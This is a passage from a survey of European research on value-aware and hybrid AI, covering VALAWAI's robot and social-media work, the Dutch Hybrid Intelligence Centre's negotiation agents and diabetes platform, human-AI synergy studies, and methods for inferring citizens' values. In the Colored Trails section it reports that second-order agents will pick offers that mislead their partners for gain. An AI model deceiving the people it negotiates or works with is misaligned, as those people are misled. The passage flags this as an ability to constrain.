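The clustering result also points to a difficulty, because the more clearly moral profiles separate political groups, the fewer opposing posts there will be near any given user. An analysis of past sharing also cannot show whether people would read the recommended posts or become less hostile after doing so, which would require an experiment with users. According to VALAWAI's *C1*, one component of the toolbox rates how desirable a post is given the user's preferences. A component like this could just as easily strengthen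 an echo chamber unless the system deliberately selects posts from the other side.

The European Innovation Council describes broader aims for social media, such as setting guardrails for moderation and promoting ethical conduct. CORDIS lists an online platform for visualising moral language among the project's deliverables. This is the closest thing to a public service, though it would help people study debates but would not moderate them.

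### Robots: six conversations and a camera

In *I Was Blind but Now I See*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2023) enabled a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face, to use what it sees in conversation. Every five seconds, the system adds a camera image to the GPT-4 prompt, which also contains everything said so far. Images make the prompt long and slow to process, so once four have accumulated, the system replaces up to three of them with a short written summary. It leaves the dialogue unchanged, because a summary of both would mostly describe the images.

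The researchers report highlights from six sessions. In a laboratory with dark windows, the robot advised the user not to work too late. In a kitchen, it suggested recipes, and in another session it worked out that by "this" the user meant the coffee machine and explained how to use it. It asked a user in a raincoat whether it was raining, and advised another to wear the jacket with a hood. When a person lying on a bathroom floor asked for help, it recognised the problem and offered advice, though in an inappropriately calm voice.

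These demonstrations show that the system can work. Abbo and Belpaeme say that a rigorous evaluation is still needed to confirm that the conversations are engaging. Even if the six sessions had been a random sample and had all gone perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. Replies took up to seven seconds at busy times, and the robot tended to lose track of the user's goal. Newer models have probably reduced both problems.

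More importantly, nothing in the system represents a value. GPT-4's instructions are to act like a friendly child, comment on the user's clothes or surroundings, and keep answers short. By Steels's definition, this robot is not value-aware. It also sends pictures from bedrooms and bathrooms to a company's servers, which raises an obvious value conflict that it cannot detect. A robot that turned its camera off when someone undressed would demonstrate the project's thesis much better.

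Other work in this domain examines how people perceive robots. CORDIS lists *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (2023) by Abbo and Belpaeme, and several studies by Ziggy O'Reilly and Serena Marchesi on how people assign moral responsibility to humanoid robots. *Moral Narratives of Robots Increase the Likelihood of Adopting the Intentional Stance* (2025), by O'Reilly, Marchesi and Agnieszka Wykowska, is named after its main finding. People take the intentional stance when they explain behaviour through beliefs and desires, as they do with each other.

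If a moral story alone can change how people explain a robot's behaviour, the project is right to warn that users' impressions are poor evidence of what the software does. Given that warning, it seems odd that the project's deliverables on CORDIS include a report on how best to encourage people to see AI systems as moral agents. A company could use such strategies to make an ordinary chatbot seem trustworthy.

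Ghent's researchers have also studied whether existing AI models can recognise values, in *Social Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors* (2025). A reliable detector would be useful to a robot, which has to detect that privacy is at stake before it can protect it. But a model may identify the right value in a picture and still choose the wrong action, so the robot's behaviour would also need testing.

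### The toolbox and its users

CORDIS lists two releases of the VALAWAI toolbox, each with a report meant to cover its adoption. VALAWAI publishes the source code on GitHub, mostly under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and its *Introduction* points developers to tutorials and demonstration scripts. Some components are still at an early stage. VALAWAI rates the one that sends e-mail at level 3 on the technology readiness scale, because it works with a test mail server but is not yet part of a larger demonstration. The component that reads e-mail has the same rating. Level 3 is within the range the EIC expected from its Challenge projects.

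There is little evidence that outsiders use the toolbox. CORDIS reports that third parties could build applications with it but does not name any that have. The most distinctive components are the hardest to reuse, since one checks a single hospital's protocol and another processes Italian posts about immigration. A hospital in another country would have to replace most of the medical part, including the formulas for the values.

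The ideas have spread somewhat further than the software. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both of the early medical papers, although a citation does not mean that anyone has run the code. Researchers also meet at the Value Engineering in AI workshops, held alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence since 2023. The proceedings published in 2025, edited by Osman and Steels, have at least 16 chapters. CORDIS credits five of them to VALAWAI, so the workshop seems to have attracted work from outside the project.

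## The Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre: augmenting people with AI

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre brings together VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft and the universities of Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Frank van Harmelen, a computer scientist at VU Amsterdam, leads the centre, which has a ten-year Gravitation grant. Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* dates the research to 2020–2029. While VALAWAI's researchers mostly work on what a machine should represent, their Dutch colleagues are more interested in how people and machines can work as a team, dividing work, understanding each other and catching each other's mistakes.

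### The 2020 research agenda

In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) require hybrid intelligence to augment people and to reach goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone. The second requirement is stricter. A program that helps a doctor make better diagnoses meets the first, but it fails the second if it would diagnose even better without her.

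Akata and colleagues argue against replacing people partly on practical grounds. They describe AI systems as "idiots savants" that match experts within a narrow range, and worry that users will overestimate this range and rely on a system where it is incompetent. People have different weaknesses, such as handling probabilities badly, thinking short-term and favouring their own group, so a mixed team could compensate for the weaknesses of both. Akata and colleagues also want people to stay in charge, with machines that challenge their thinking but do not rule them. This second argument, unlike the practical one, would still apply if machines became better at everything.

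The agenda has four lines of research. These are examples of the questions in each:

| Line | Research question |
| --- | --- |
| Collaborative | How can an agent use a model of other minds to plan work with people? |
| Adaptive | How can a system that keeps learning respect legal, ethical and safety constraints written as explicit rules? |
| Responsible | How can developers verify a system's design and behaviour to prove its ethical "scope"? |
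| Explainable | How can researchers evaluate the quality and strength of an explanation? |

The research lines sometimes conflict. A system that adapts to its user can adapt in unsafe ways. It is also harder to explain, because developers have to reconstruct what it had learned when it made a decision. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and expect one or two causes rather than the whole chain, so a record of the computation is not enough as an explanation.

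Within the responsible line, Akata and colleagues distinguish ethical reasoning *about* systems, which people do, from ethical reasoning *by* systems. For software that recommends ventilation, lawyers might ask whether the manufacturer is liable for harm even without negligence, and designers might work out which values of patients and staff conflict. When the software itself does the reasoning, it weighs autonomy against beneficence. Developers can give it a moral theory to apply, or let users state their norms and values while it is running. Akata and colleagues consider the latter approach especially relevant to personal technologies because the right kind of support depends so much on context.

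Akata and colleagues use "ethics by design" for systems that reason about the ethical consequences of their own actions. Confusingly, Dainow and Brey use the same phrase for a development process in which people do the reasoning, which the Dutch agenda calls "ethics in design". VALAWAI's treatment planner is an attempt to build a system that does the reasoning itself, although the doctor still makes the decision.

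### Agents that reason about other minds

Within the collaborative line, research on theory of mind has the most developed method. A first-order belief is about what someone else wants or believes, such as "she wants the white chip". A second-order belief is about what someone else believes about others' minds, such as "she thinks that I want the white chip". In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) built software agents with different levels of theory of mind at the University of Groningen and had them negotiate in a game called Colored Trails.

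Two players start in the middle of a board of 25 coloured tiles. Each has four coloured chips and a goal that the other player does not know. A player must hand in a chip of the matching colour to step onto a tile. A step towards the goal earns 100 points, reaching it earns another 500, and each unused chip earns 50. The players take turns offering trades until one accepts or withdraws, and both lose a point each round.

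A zero-order agent does not represent its partner's goals at all. It learns from experience how likely the partner is to accept each offer *O*, and chooses the offer with the highest expected score:

$$EV(O) = b(O)\,\pi(O) + \big(1-b(O)\big)\,\pi(D_0)$$

Here *b*(*O*) is the estimated probability of acceptance, π(*O*) is the agent's score after the trade, and π(*D*<sub>0</sub>) is its score with the original chips. Suppose the agent is three steps from its goal but can only take two, and has two grey chips left over. It scores 300 without a trade and needs a white chip to finish. Asking for two white chips in return for one grey would bring its score to 900, while offering both grey chips for one white would bring it to 800. If it puts the chances of acceptance at 50% and 70%, the expected scores are 600 and 650, so it makes the more generous offer. (This ignores the small cost of each round.)

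A first-order agent also works out what it would do in its partner's position. It might compare offering two grey chips for one white with offering two grey and one black for two white. Both trades take the agent to its goal with no chips left, so it has no preference between them. But if the partner's goal is in the bottom left corner, the first trade gains the partner 50 points and the second gains it 200. The agent does not know where that goal is, so it repeats the calculation for every possible location and finds that the second offer is usually better for the partner. It also learns from the offers it receives. If the partner asks for a black chip in return for a grey one, the agent can rule out every goal for which that trade would leave the partner worse off.

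A second-order agent expects its partner to draw the same kind of conclusion from the agent's offers, so it can use an offer to communicate. In one example, one offer lets the partner rule out five locations as the agent's goal, while another rules out only two. The agent can choose the more informative offer to get a useful counteroffer, or one that misleads the partner.

de Weerd and colleagues ran 10 simulations of 1,000 games for each pairing of agents, after 200 practice games. Zero-order agents could cooperate surprisingly well, but each did better individually by adjusting to its partner more slowly, and if neither adjusted at all, negotiation failed. A first-order agent prevented this failure, though its zero-order partner usually took the larger share. Second-order agents beat first-order ones. When two second-order agents met, they split the gains fairly evenly, and the behaviour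 that was best for each was also best for the pair. Even so, the best total for two second-order agents was lower than the best total for two zero-order agents, partly because they negotiated for longer.

They then had 27 students each play 24 games, eight against each type of agent, without telling them that the agents differed in this way. On average, the students scored 60 points more than the zero-order agent and 50 points less than the first-order agent, and their scores did not differ significantly from the second-order agent's. Games with the second-order agent came closer to outcomes where neither side could gain without the other losing. They used a third-order agent to estimate how the students were reasoning by comparing the students' offers with those of the simpler agents. The offers looked significantly more like second-order reasoning when the opponent was a second-order agent.

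This suggests that a machine can lead people to reason in more sophisticated ways, which would be valuable in a mixed team. The evidence is not conclusive, because each type of agent had its own set of eight boards, and the boards could have encouraged different offers. Swapping the boards between agents would settle this. Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge provide some support from a different game, a larger relative of rock-paper-scissors, where they also found that people adjusted their level of reasoning to that of a computer opponent.

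The benefits of theory of mind also depend on the setting. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022), the same Groningen researchers simulated a version of the game in which two agents compete to trade with a third. Theory of mind helped little when the board, chips and goals stayed the same, because a simple agent could learn which offers worked. It helped much more when all three changed from game to game.

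Verbrugge and Verheij co-authored the centre's agenda, but a separate Dutch research grant paid for the Colored Trails studies, and the 2015 experiments predate the centre. Van Harmelen has summarised game experiments at Groningen, probably including this work, as showing that a computer plays better the more information it has about its opponent. That is too simple, because the first-order agents gained little from the information they had. It also omits that a second-order agent will mislead its partner whenever it expects to benefit. Developers of a health adviser or a research assistant would need to constrain this ability as well as build it.

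### Diabetes, microsurgery and research

When the centre won its grant, the University of Groningen's *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019) announced applications in education, healthcare and science. Robots and virtual agents would help children with concentration problems to study, keep children company on cancer wards, and help scientists to formulate hypotheses and design experiments. The agenda includes similar scenarios and refers to early tests, such as a study of how robots can get acquainted with children, with 75 participants aged 8 to 11. The 2019 announcement did not include the diabetes and microsurgery projects.

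Work on diabetes advice has advanced furthest. Dudzik, van der Waa and Kamphorst (2024) argue that developers of existing products pay too little attention to how closely patients with type 2 diabetes have to work with health professionals and other carers. The centre's response is a dialogue platform called CHIP, which consists of six separate modules (den Hengst, Alaka and Kamphorst, 2026, *Collaborative hybrid intelligence platform CHIP*).

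If a patient types that she likes cycling, one module turns the sentence into a triple of subject, relation and object, roughly "patient, likes, cycling". Another stores the triple in a network of facts about her, next to a network of general knowledge about diabetes. A reasoning module applies rules to both networks to determine whether the system should ask another question or give advice. A fourth module puts the result into words, using templates or a language model. The last two modules provide the chat window and keep a log. Because her preferences are explicit, a nurse could in principle see why the system suggested cycling and not swimming.

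Visitors to a 2024 conference could talk to an interactive prototype and watch it update its knowledge, according to *Intelligent Support Systems for Lifestyle Change* (2024). CHIP is still research software, at version 0.0.1. Researchers have used it to compare ways of extracting facts from conversation and to study how to detect patients who misreport their diet or exercise. Detecting misreporting might be medically helpful, but it would also test how far patients trust the system. Most of the studies that would show whether CHIP improves people's habits are still proposals. Only patients can use the chat window so far. Den Hengst and colleagues leave direct conversations with clinicians and family members to future work, so CHIP still lacks much of the teamwork that was supposed to distinguish it from other health apps.

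The microsurgery project is at an earlier stage. According to VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, surgeons at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam want to control their camera with AI that understands medical language, but the article describes no trial. It also mentions a research assistant, which the centre compares to a Google DeepMind program that works with scientists. In the agenda's version, an assistant searches dozens of databases for a chemist and finds within a day that a promising compound has already failed. Van Harmelen considers AI good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but gives no results for the centre's own assistant.

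The centre's influence on other researchers is easier to see. It founded a conference series on hybrid human-artificial intelligence, with the first three editions in Amsterdam, Munich and Malmö and the fourth planned for Pisa. Van Harmelen also reports that other scientists have cited the agenda hundreds of times. Training researchers took longer to show results because doctorates take years. The first group of PhD students had nearly finished by December 2023, according to the University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023).

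### Do people and machines complement each other?

The agenda's definition of hybrid intelligence requires what researchers now call synergy, meaning that a human-AI team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation only requires the team to beat the person. Many experiments compare people with and without AI, which measures augmentation but cannot detect synergy because the AI is not tested alone.

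*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, combining them produced synergy (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, doing so produced a loss (*g* = −0.54). Both effects appeared in one set of experiments. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at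 it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

These experiments mostly used AI from before the current generation of chatbots, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and reports almost the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The researchers' own checks of the automated process were also small. Still, the two reviews have almost no studies in common, and both found that augmentation is normal but synergy is not.

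Two findings in the newer review are encouraging for the centre. Teams did better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They also had larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, whereas explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments, so they are good reasons to run controlled trials but do not show what caused the gains.

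Some studies do find synergy. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. Conversations with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised their accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and even Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 39%, raised it by about 16. People improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. In a separate dataset, people who received fixed advice and could not reply did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. Dialogue therefore seems to matter, as the centre assumed.

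The study also connects synergy to theory of mind. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI had worked better with it, but were no better at solving problems alone. Because the researchers measured this awareness from the same conversations, the measure may partly reflect good prompting. They also conclude that people adapted to the AI without it adapting to them. The centre's adaptive line is meant to fill this gap, although both models are now old and newer ones may have narrowed it.

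The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and machines made different mistakes that cancelled out. This complementarity comes from pooling opinions and does not require anyone to explain, adapt or negotiate, so a hospital could benefit from it without most of the centre's agenda.

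### The machine weaknesses of 2020

In 2020, Akata and colleagues wrote that AI fell short on general world knowledge, common sense, collaboration, adaptability, explanation, and responsibility for norms and values. VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence* still gives nearly the same list as a description of current technology, but much of it is out of date. World knowledge is now one of the strengths of language models, and even GPT-4 matched people on most tests of theory of mind. Adapting to a partner and acting responsibly are more plausible weaknesses, although a model that doesn't do these things reliably may still be able to do them.

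Van Harmelen has since claimed, more specifically, that AI still cannot formulate new hypotheses or design new experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models could design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent carried out the experiments in every run. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the researchers compared the models with the best human attempt.

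Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above the human level. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. AI can therefore design experiments, at least in a field where feedback is fast and a score shows whether an idea worked. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient.

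The claim about hypotheses has slightly more support. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. But they found none among the human submissions either, so this isn't evidence of a human advantage on these problems. Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best human researchers first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The benchmark gave everyone the problem, so it did not test who is better at choosing one.

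These remaining differences suggest how a mixed research team might divide its work today, with people choosing problems and checking significance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends giving each task to whichever side has proved better at it, and deciding in advance when people and AI should judge independently before talking. Any such division will need frequent revision. The efficiency of the best models on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a ten-year programme cannot safely assume that machines will keep doing the same things badly.

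The diabetes project has a stronger basis, because the patient mostly contributes information and authority rather than skill. She knows what she ate, what she can afford and whether she likes the gym, and even a better model would need that information from her. She also has the right to decide how to live, even if the system's recommendations would make her healthier. The agenda's argument about who should be in charge is based on that right, and does not depend on people outperforming machines.

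## How Dutch researchers estimate what people value

Software meant to respect people's values first needs an estimate of them. Questionnaires are a poor source, because people often give incomplete or hypothetical answers that do not match how they behave. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) propose inferring values from what people do and how they justify it. They divide this value inference into three tasks: identifying which values matter in a context, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the rankings of many people.

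The Dutch and Spanish groups wrote the paper together. Its authors work at TU Delft, CSIC and the University of Barcelona, and acknowledge funding from the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, VALAWAI and TAILOR. The same eight people also wrote *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence* (2023). VALAWAI can use this work because its method for scoring norms against values requires the values as input.

On the third task, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), another joint Dutch-Spanish paper, combines individual value systems into one. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) instead forms several group agreements, so that people with very different priorities do not have to share one.

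### Axies: drawing up a list of values

Psychologists have produced lists of general values that are supposed to apply everywhere. The best known, by Shalom Schwartz, has ten, including security, tradition and self-direction. A council planning its energy policy learns little from knowing that residents prefer self-direction to security. It would learn more by asking whether they care more about the landscape or energy independence, and residents would probably find that question easier to answer.

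*What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) presents Axies, a method for finding context-specific values, named after the Greek word for values. The Hybrid Intelligence Centre partly funded the work. Axies starts from a collection of opinions, which the researchers took from two Dutch consultations in spring 2020. Citizens chose between policies and could explain their choices. The consultation on lifting COVID-19 restrictions provided 59,461 opinions, and the one on energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân provided 3,221.

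In the first phase, three annotators work separately. A language model turns every opinion into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The program then shows each annotator the opinion farthest from those the group has already seen and from the values she has already recorded, so she sees a wide range of views without reading thousands of near-duplicates. One participant who wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again wrote that "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona". An annotator might record this as the value of mental health, with loneliness as a keyword. She stops when new opinions no longer change her list of values.

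In the second phase, the three annotators merge their lists. The program sets the order by showing them the two most similar values first, and the annotators decide whether to combine them, reword them or keep them separate. Finally, for each value, they write a goal that explains what it means to hold that value.

To evaluate Axies, the researchers had each of two groups of three annotators make one list of values for COVID-19 policy and another for energy policy. The annotators spent a little over an hour each on the first phase and about two hours together on the second, and each list had between 9 and 14 values. Two graduate students with a background in policy then rated how useful each value would be to a policymaker, without knowing which list it came from. For COVID-19 policy, they rated the COVID-19 values well above both the energy values and Schwartz's. For energy policy, the energy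 values led by a similar margin.

The researchers also recruited 72 crowd workers, who found Schwartz's values about as clear as the COVID-19 values and clearer than the energy values. But when the workers labelled opinions from the two consultations, they used the Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about where they applied, although agreement was low for every list. Part of this advantage comes from the annotators having derived the Axies values from the same consultations. That is hardly a fault in a method designed for one context, but it limits what can be concluded about how the lists would perform in others.

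It is less certain that different annotators would arrive at the same list. The researchers call the two groups' lists consistent because every value in one list overlapped with at least one value in the other. They measured overlap as the number of opinions labelled with both values, divided by the number labelled with either. A single shared opinion was enough to count as overlap. The researchers accept that this finding needs a better experiment.

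Some entries are also odd as values. One energy list includes "inevitability". The other includes "distrust", with the goal that government and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems. The "distrust" entry is closer to a norm than a value, and it was the only Axies entry that crowd workers rated as unclear on average.

The study did not compare Axies with the same procedure without the AI, so it cannot show whether the language processing saved time or improved the lists. In their joint paper with the Spanish group, Liscio and colleagues also concede that the method involves citizens only passively, since a few experts decide which values underlie their words.

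### From points and reasons to a ranking

The second task is to estimate how a particular person ranks the values on the list. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) calls this ranking the person's value preferences. The study used the same energy consultation, but instead of the Axies lists it used a list of 18 values that four other annotators had already drawn up by reading the responses. It therefore does not show how well Axies and the estimation method work together.

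The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options. Of the participants, 876 explained at least one choice, which gave 3,229 explanations. The researchers kept five of the most common values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. They left out "necessity", despite its 431 mentions, because they did not consider it a well-formulated value.

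Each person's choices give one estimate. The researchers first built a table, *VO*, that links values to options. It contains a 1 if at least 20 explanations from all participants connected the value with the option, and a 0 otherwise. They then computed

$$U = VO \times C^{\top}$$

where *C* is the list of points the person gave to each option. Each value's score in *U* is therefore the total number of points she gave to options linked to that value. Her explanations give a second estimate, which is simply how often she mentions each value.

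Suppose a resident called Femke gives 60 points to letting inhabitants organise their own energy, 25 to leaving it to the market and 15 to energy storage. She explains only her first choice, writing that she wants to decide for herself what goes on her roof. Her points suggest that she cares most about cost-effectiveness, but she writes only about self-determination.

When the two estimates conflict, the researchers trust the explanation. Cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation all rank above self-determination in the estimate from Femke's points, but she did not give any of them as a reason. The method concludes that they were irrelevant to her first choice and takes away the 60 points they received from it:

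| Value | Score from Femke's points | Score after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 85 | 25 |
| Cooperation | 85 | 25 |
| Nature and landscape | 75 | 75 |
| Self-determination | 75 | 75 |

A further rule breaks ties in favour of values the person mentioned, so self-determination comes first. That seems right, but the rest of the ranking is questionable. Nature rises from joint last to second, although Femke never mentioned it. The method removes points only from values that rank above the one she named, so nature kept its points because it had started no higher than self-determination.

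A third rule applies when people give different reasons for different options. If someone supports one option because of leadership and another because of self-determination, the rule unlinks each value from the option where they did not mention it. The combined method applies this rule first, then the correction, then the tie-break.

### How well the estimates match human judgement

Two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' points and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They made 1,047 comparisons, mostly different ones, and answered "I do not know" in 281. Both gave a judgement on 269 comparisons, and they agreed on 122 of them. Their kappa score, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.247. The researchers had chosen pairs of values on which their methods disagreed, so these comparisons were probably harder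 than average.

On the 122 comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the estimate from choices alone. Counting mentions in the explanations did almost as well. The tie-break changed few rankings when used alone, and the rule about different reasons did slightly worse than choices alone.

The figure of 2.64 makes the combined method look better than it is, because the estimate from choices was a weak comparison. All six options were linked to cost-effectiveness, so that estimate ranked cost-effectiveness first, or joint first, for every participant, whatever they chose. A table with different weights for each link would have been a fairer comparison. The evaluators also read the explanations, and may have relied on them as heavily as the method does. Their agreement with the method is useful evidence that it ranks values much as a person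 reading the same response would, but only the participants could confirm whether the ranking was right.

A council would also get different advice from the two best methods. On average, counting mentions puts leadership first, while the combined method puts it fourth of five. One reason may be that people repeat the wording of the option they are explaining. Of the 458 mentions of leadership, 349 came from people explaining why they wanted the municipality to take the lead, and 305 of the 391 mentions of self-determination came from explanations of the option to let inhabitants do it themselves. Describing the options in more neutral terms would help show how many of these mentions reflect people's values.

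### Choosing whom to ask

A conflict between points and explanation can have two causes. The software may have misread the explanation, or the person may really have chosen one thing and argued for another. In either case, the obvious solution is to ask her. Because a council cannot question everyone, the researchers proposed a disambiguation strategy that starts with the people whose two estimates differ most. They measure the difference with the Kemeny distance:

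$$d(R_C,R_M)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\left|x^{C}_{jk}-x^{M}_{jk}\right|$$

Here *R<sub>C</sub>* is the ranking from choices and *R<sub>M</sub>* the ranking from explanations. For each ranking, *x<sub>jk</sub>* is 1 if value *j* is above value *k*, −1 if it is below and 0 if they are tied. A pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the two rankings order it in opposite ways, and 1 if it is tied in only one ranking. With five values, the maximum distance is 20. Femke's distance is 12, well above the consultation average of 8.0, so the system would probably ask her early on whether it had correctly interpreted her explanation as being about self-determination.

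The researchers tested this strategy in a simulation. They trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, to recognise the five values in explanations. Training started with labelled explanations from 10% of the participants, and in each of five rounds the strategy selected another 39 people whose explanations would be labelled. One baseline selected 39 people at random. The other selected the 145 explanations for which the model's predictions were least certain, regardless of who wrote them.

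The strategy did no better than either baseline. Once the model had seen about 30% of the explanations, all three came close to the best result, an *F*<sub>1</sub> score of 0.64 from training on all the data. A score of 1 would mean that the model found every value and made no false identifications. With about 15% of the data, the baseline that ignored people gave slightly worse value rankings, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion.

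The researchers suggest that the distance may be a poor guide to who is worth asking. For example, if Femke's explanation had mentioned none of the five values, all five would have tied in the second estimate, but her distance would still have been 8 because the measure counts silence as disagreement. In the simulation, the strategy favoured people who had written less than average, which gave the model less to learn from. Counting only pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders would be a simple improvement.

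The simulation also left out the main benefit of asking people, which is that they can give reasons the annotators missed. It took the answers from the existing labels, as if every participant had replied and confirmed the annotators' reading. A real Femke might reply that cost was her main reason but had seemed too obvious to mention. The disappointing result is about training a language model with few examples, and it leaves open whether talking to people improves estimates of their values.

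### Does a choice reveal a value?

Choices alone are weak evidence of values. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that different values can lead to the same behaviour. One household may install solar panels to save money and its neighbour to reduce emissions. Liscio and colleagues cite a more general argument, made by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong in 2018, that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it. The observer also needs an assumption about how she makes decisions. For example, Femke may have given 25 points to the market because she likes competition, or because she misunderstood what the option would do.

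Liscio and colleagues take their account of valuing from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Someone who values privacy, for example, will consider it whenever a decision could affect it. So if Femke thought about her values before she chose, they should appear in her explanation.

However, if Haidt is right that moral reasoning mostly defends intuitive judgements, Femke may be giving reasons that sound good to her rather than the ones that led to her judgement. Liscio and colleagues answer that they study valuing as a deliberative process, in order to support public participation and make it more legitimate. They do not aim to model how individuals make moral decisions.

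This is a good answer for a council. A resident who fears for the price of her house may write about the landscape instead, and a council that protects the landscape has at least responded to the reason she was willing to give in public. The answer is less convincing for software that acts on one person's behalf, such as a health adviser, because reasons that do not drive a person's behaviour will be a bad guide to what that person will do or be content with. Researchers could test this by asking people to make a new choice some weeks later and checking whether the ranking from their points or the ranking from their explanations better predicts that choice. The energy study had no such follow-up.

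### Language models that read values

More recent studies use general-purpose language models. In *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues at Delft trained models to predict whether people would see different values in the same argument. They used eight values and the labels of four annotators from an existing collection of 9,324 arguments. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 reached an *F*<sub>1</sub> score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Predicting each annotator's labels separately and then comparing the predictions scored 0.36 at best, which is worse than guessing.

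They suggest that a moderator could use such warnings to ask follow-up questions during a public debate. The warnings look more promising than the Kemeny distance for deciding whom to ask, because they identify a particular ambiguous argument and do not treat silence as conflict. The researchers tested only the predictions, not whether the questions would help.

In the other Delft study, *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five computer science students labelled the values in 50 explanations from the energy consultation. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa score of 0.0144. This may be partly because they chose from 54 labels based on Schwartz's theory, the kind of general list that Axies was meant to replace. The researchers then grouped these labels into 20 broader ones. Still, the low score is a reason not to treat any one reader's labels as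 the truth.

Dobrinoiu and colleagues then asked the same Llama model to predict each student's value labels. Without any information about the student, its average score was 0.217. It did better when the prompt also showed how the student had labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of that explanation and of similar ones. With ten examples, the average rose to about 0.35, and the best result for any student was 0.444. No single kind of label helped on its own. The model was small by current standards, so a newer one might do better. The method requires the student to label the same explanation in four other ways first, so it would be quicker to ask her which values she sees in it.

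Other researchers want to infer values from text that people produce anyway. *EAVIT* (2025) tested this idea on simulated people. GPT-4 received 20 real people's answers to a questionnaire about Schwartz's values, then played each person and wrote their opinions on 20 social topics. The method largely recovered the original values from these texts. But this is an easy test, because a model told to express certain values probably does so more clearly and consistently than a person would. *AI and My Values* (2026) uses more realistic text, from about a month of casual daily chats with real participants. It compares the AI's inferred values with a human baseline and studies how the participants see the results. The energy study needed a check like this because its evaluators were outsiders.

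Asking people about their values through a chatbot may also change their answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared people who discussed a dilemma with a language model to people who only read a fixed set of AI-generated considerations. The model was instructed not to argue for any values or recommend an action, and its instructions named no values. The conversations still temporarily shifted people's reported priorities towards personal concerns. A chatbot that asked Femke to clarify her explanation could have the same effect and then record her changed answer as a correction. Liscio and colleagues want conversations with AI to help people reflect on their values, so some change is intended, but a council would need to know whether it came from reflection or from the chatbot. The council could collect everyone's points and written reasons before any conversation begins, keep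 the versions from before and after, and ask again a few weeks later to see which one lasted.

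## Responsible AI in Sweden: accountability, responsibility and transparency

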